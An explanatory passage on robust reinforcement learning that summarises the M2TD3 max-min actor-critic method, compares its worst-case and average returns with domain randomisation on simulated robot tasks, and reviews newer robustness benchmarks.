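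*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods on simulated robots whose physical settings, such as mass, stay fixed during each attempt. Both use the same basic learning algorithm, but one, M3DDPG, assumes the worst setting at every step, while the other assumes a single worst setting for the whole attempt. The second had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks. Preparing for settings that change during an attempt, which could not happen in these tasks, lowered M3DDPG's worst-case performance.

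### M2TD3: worst and average scores side by side

Tanabe and colleagues' main method, M2TD3, trains a value network that takes the physical settings as an input, so it can predict the policy's return under any settings. M2TD3 improves the policy while searching for the settings that lower this predicted return most.

Updating both sides at once in small steps avoids a problem that arises when each side fully optimises in turn. Suppose one side picks x to maximise y² − x² + 4xy and the other picks y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. But if y starts at 1, the best replies are x = 2, then y = −4, then x = −8, and the values keep doubling in size instead of converging.

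The program also tracks five candidates for the worst settings, because a policy that is robust around one bad setting may fail at another. On one pendulum task, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

The researchers tested each policy on an evenly spaced grid of settings, with 30 attempts at each, and compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation, which trains on random settings to raise the average. Some of the results, averaged over ten training runs:

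| Robot and version | Worst: M2TD3 | Worst: random settings | Average: M2TD3 | Average: random settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 5,790 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 468 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
| Inverted pendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 966 | 932 |
| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 2,310 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| HalfCheetah, narrow range | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

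Across all 19 tasks, M2TD3 did better on both measures in six, had a better worst case but a lower average in seven, and did worse on both in six. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

The loss in average return varies a great deal. On Ant 2, M2TD3 raised worst-case return by 2,490 points and lowered average return by 880, while on HalfCheetah 2 it raised worst-case return by 490 and lowered the average by 1,440. A trade-off is more likely with M2TD3 than with DRATS, which gives the agent a task label. M2TD3's policy doesn't receive the robot's settings, so it has to use the same rule for a light robot and a heavy one.

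The last row of the table shows a different kind of loss. When the settings vary little, a policy that does well on average does well everywhere, and random training is easier to get right. Tanabe and colleagues conclude that M2TD3 had reached a poor solution, because a perfect maximin policy couldn't have a lower worst case than a policy trained for the average. A softened version of the worst-case objective beat M2TD3 on nine of the 19 tasks by each measure, so softening made no clear difference.

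### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have usually tested robust methods on different robots with different disturbances, which makes the results hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) introduced a common set of tasks with disturbances. Chen and colleagues extended this approach in October 2026 with a library of 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. Their tests include changes in the dynamics, sensor errors, altered actions, delays and moved goals.

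In the main comparison, robust methods scored higher on average than standard ones at all four levels of disturbance. Both groups scored lower at the most severe level than at the mildest, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.1 on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined several disturbances, even the strongest robust algorithms scored less than half their scores in the undisturbed task.

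A form of domain randomisation, which doesn't train for the worst case, coped best with changed dynamics. This is only weak evidence against worst-case training, because domain randomisation and the adversarially trained method used different basic learning algorithms, and Chen and colleagues note that the basic algorithm affects the results. Their scores are also averages over disturbances, so a method that gave up some average performance for a better worst case would score lower even if it worked as intended.
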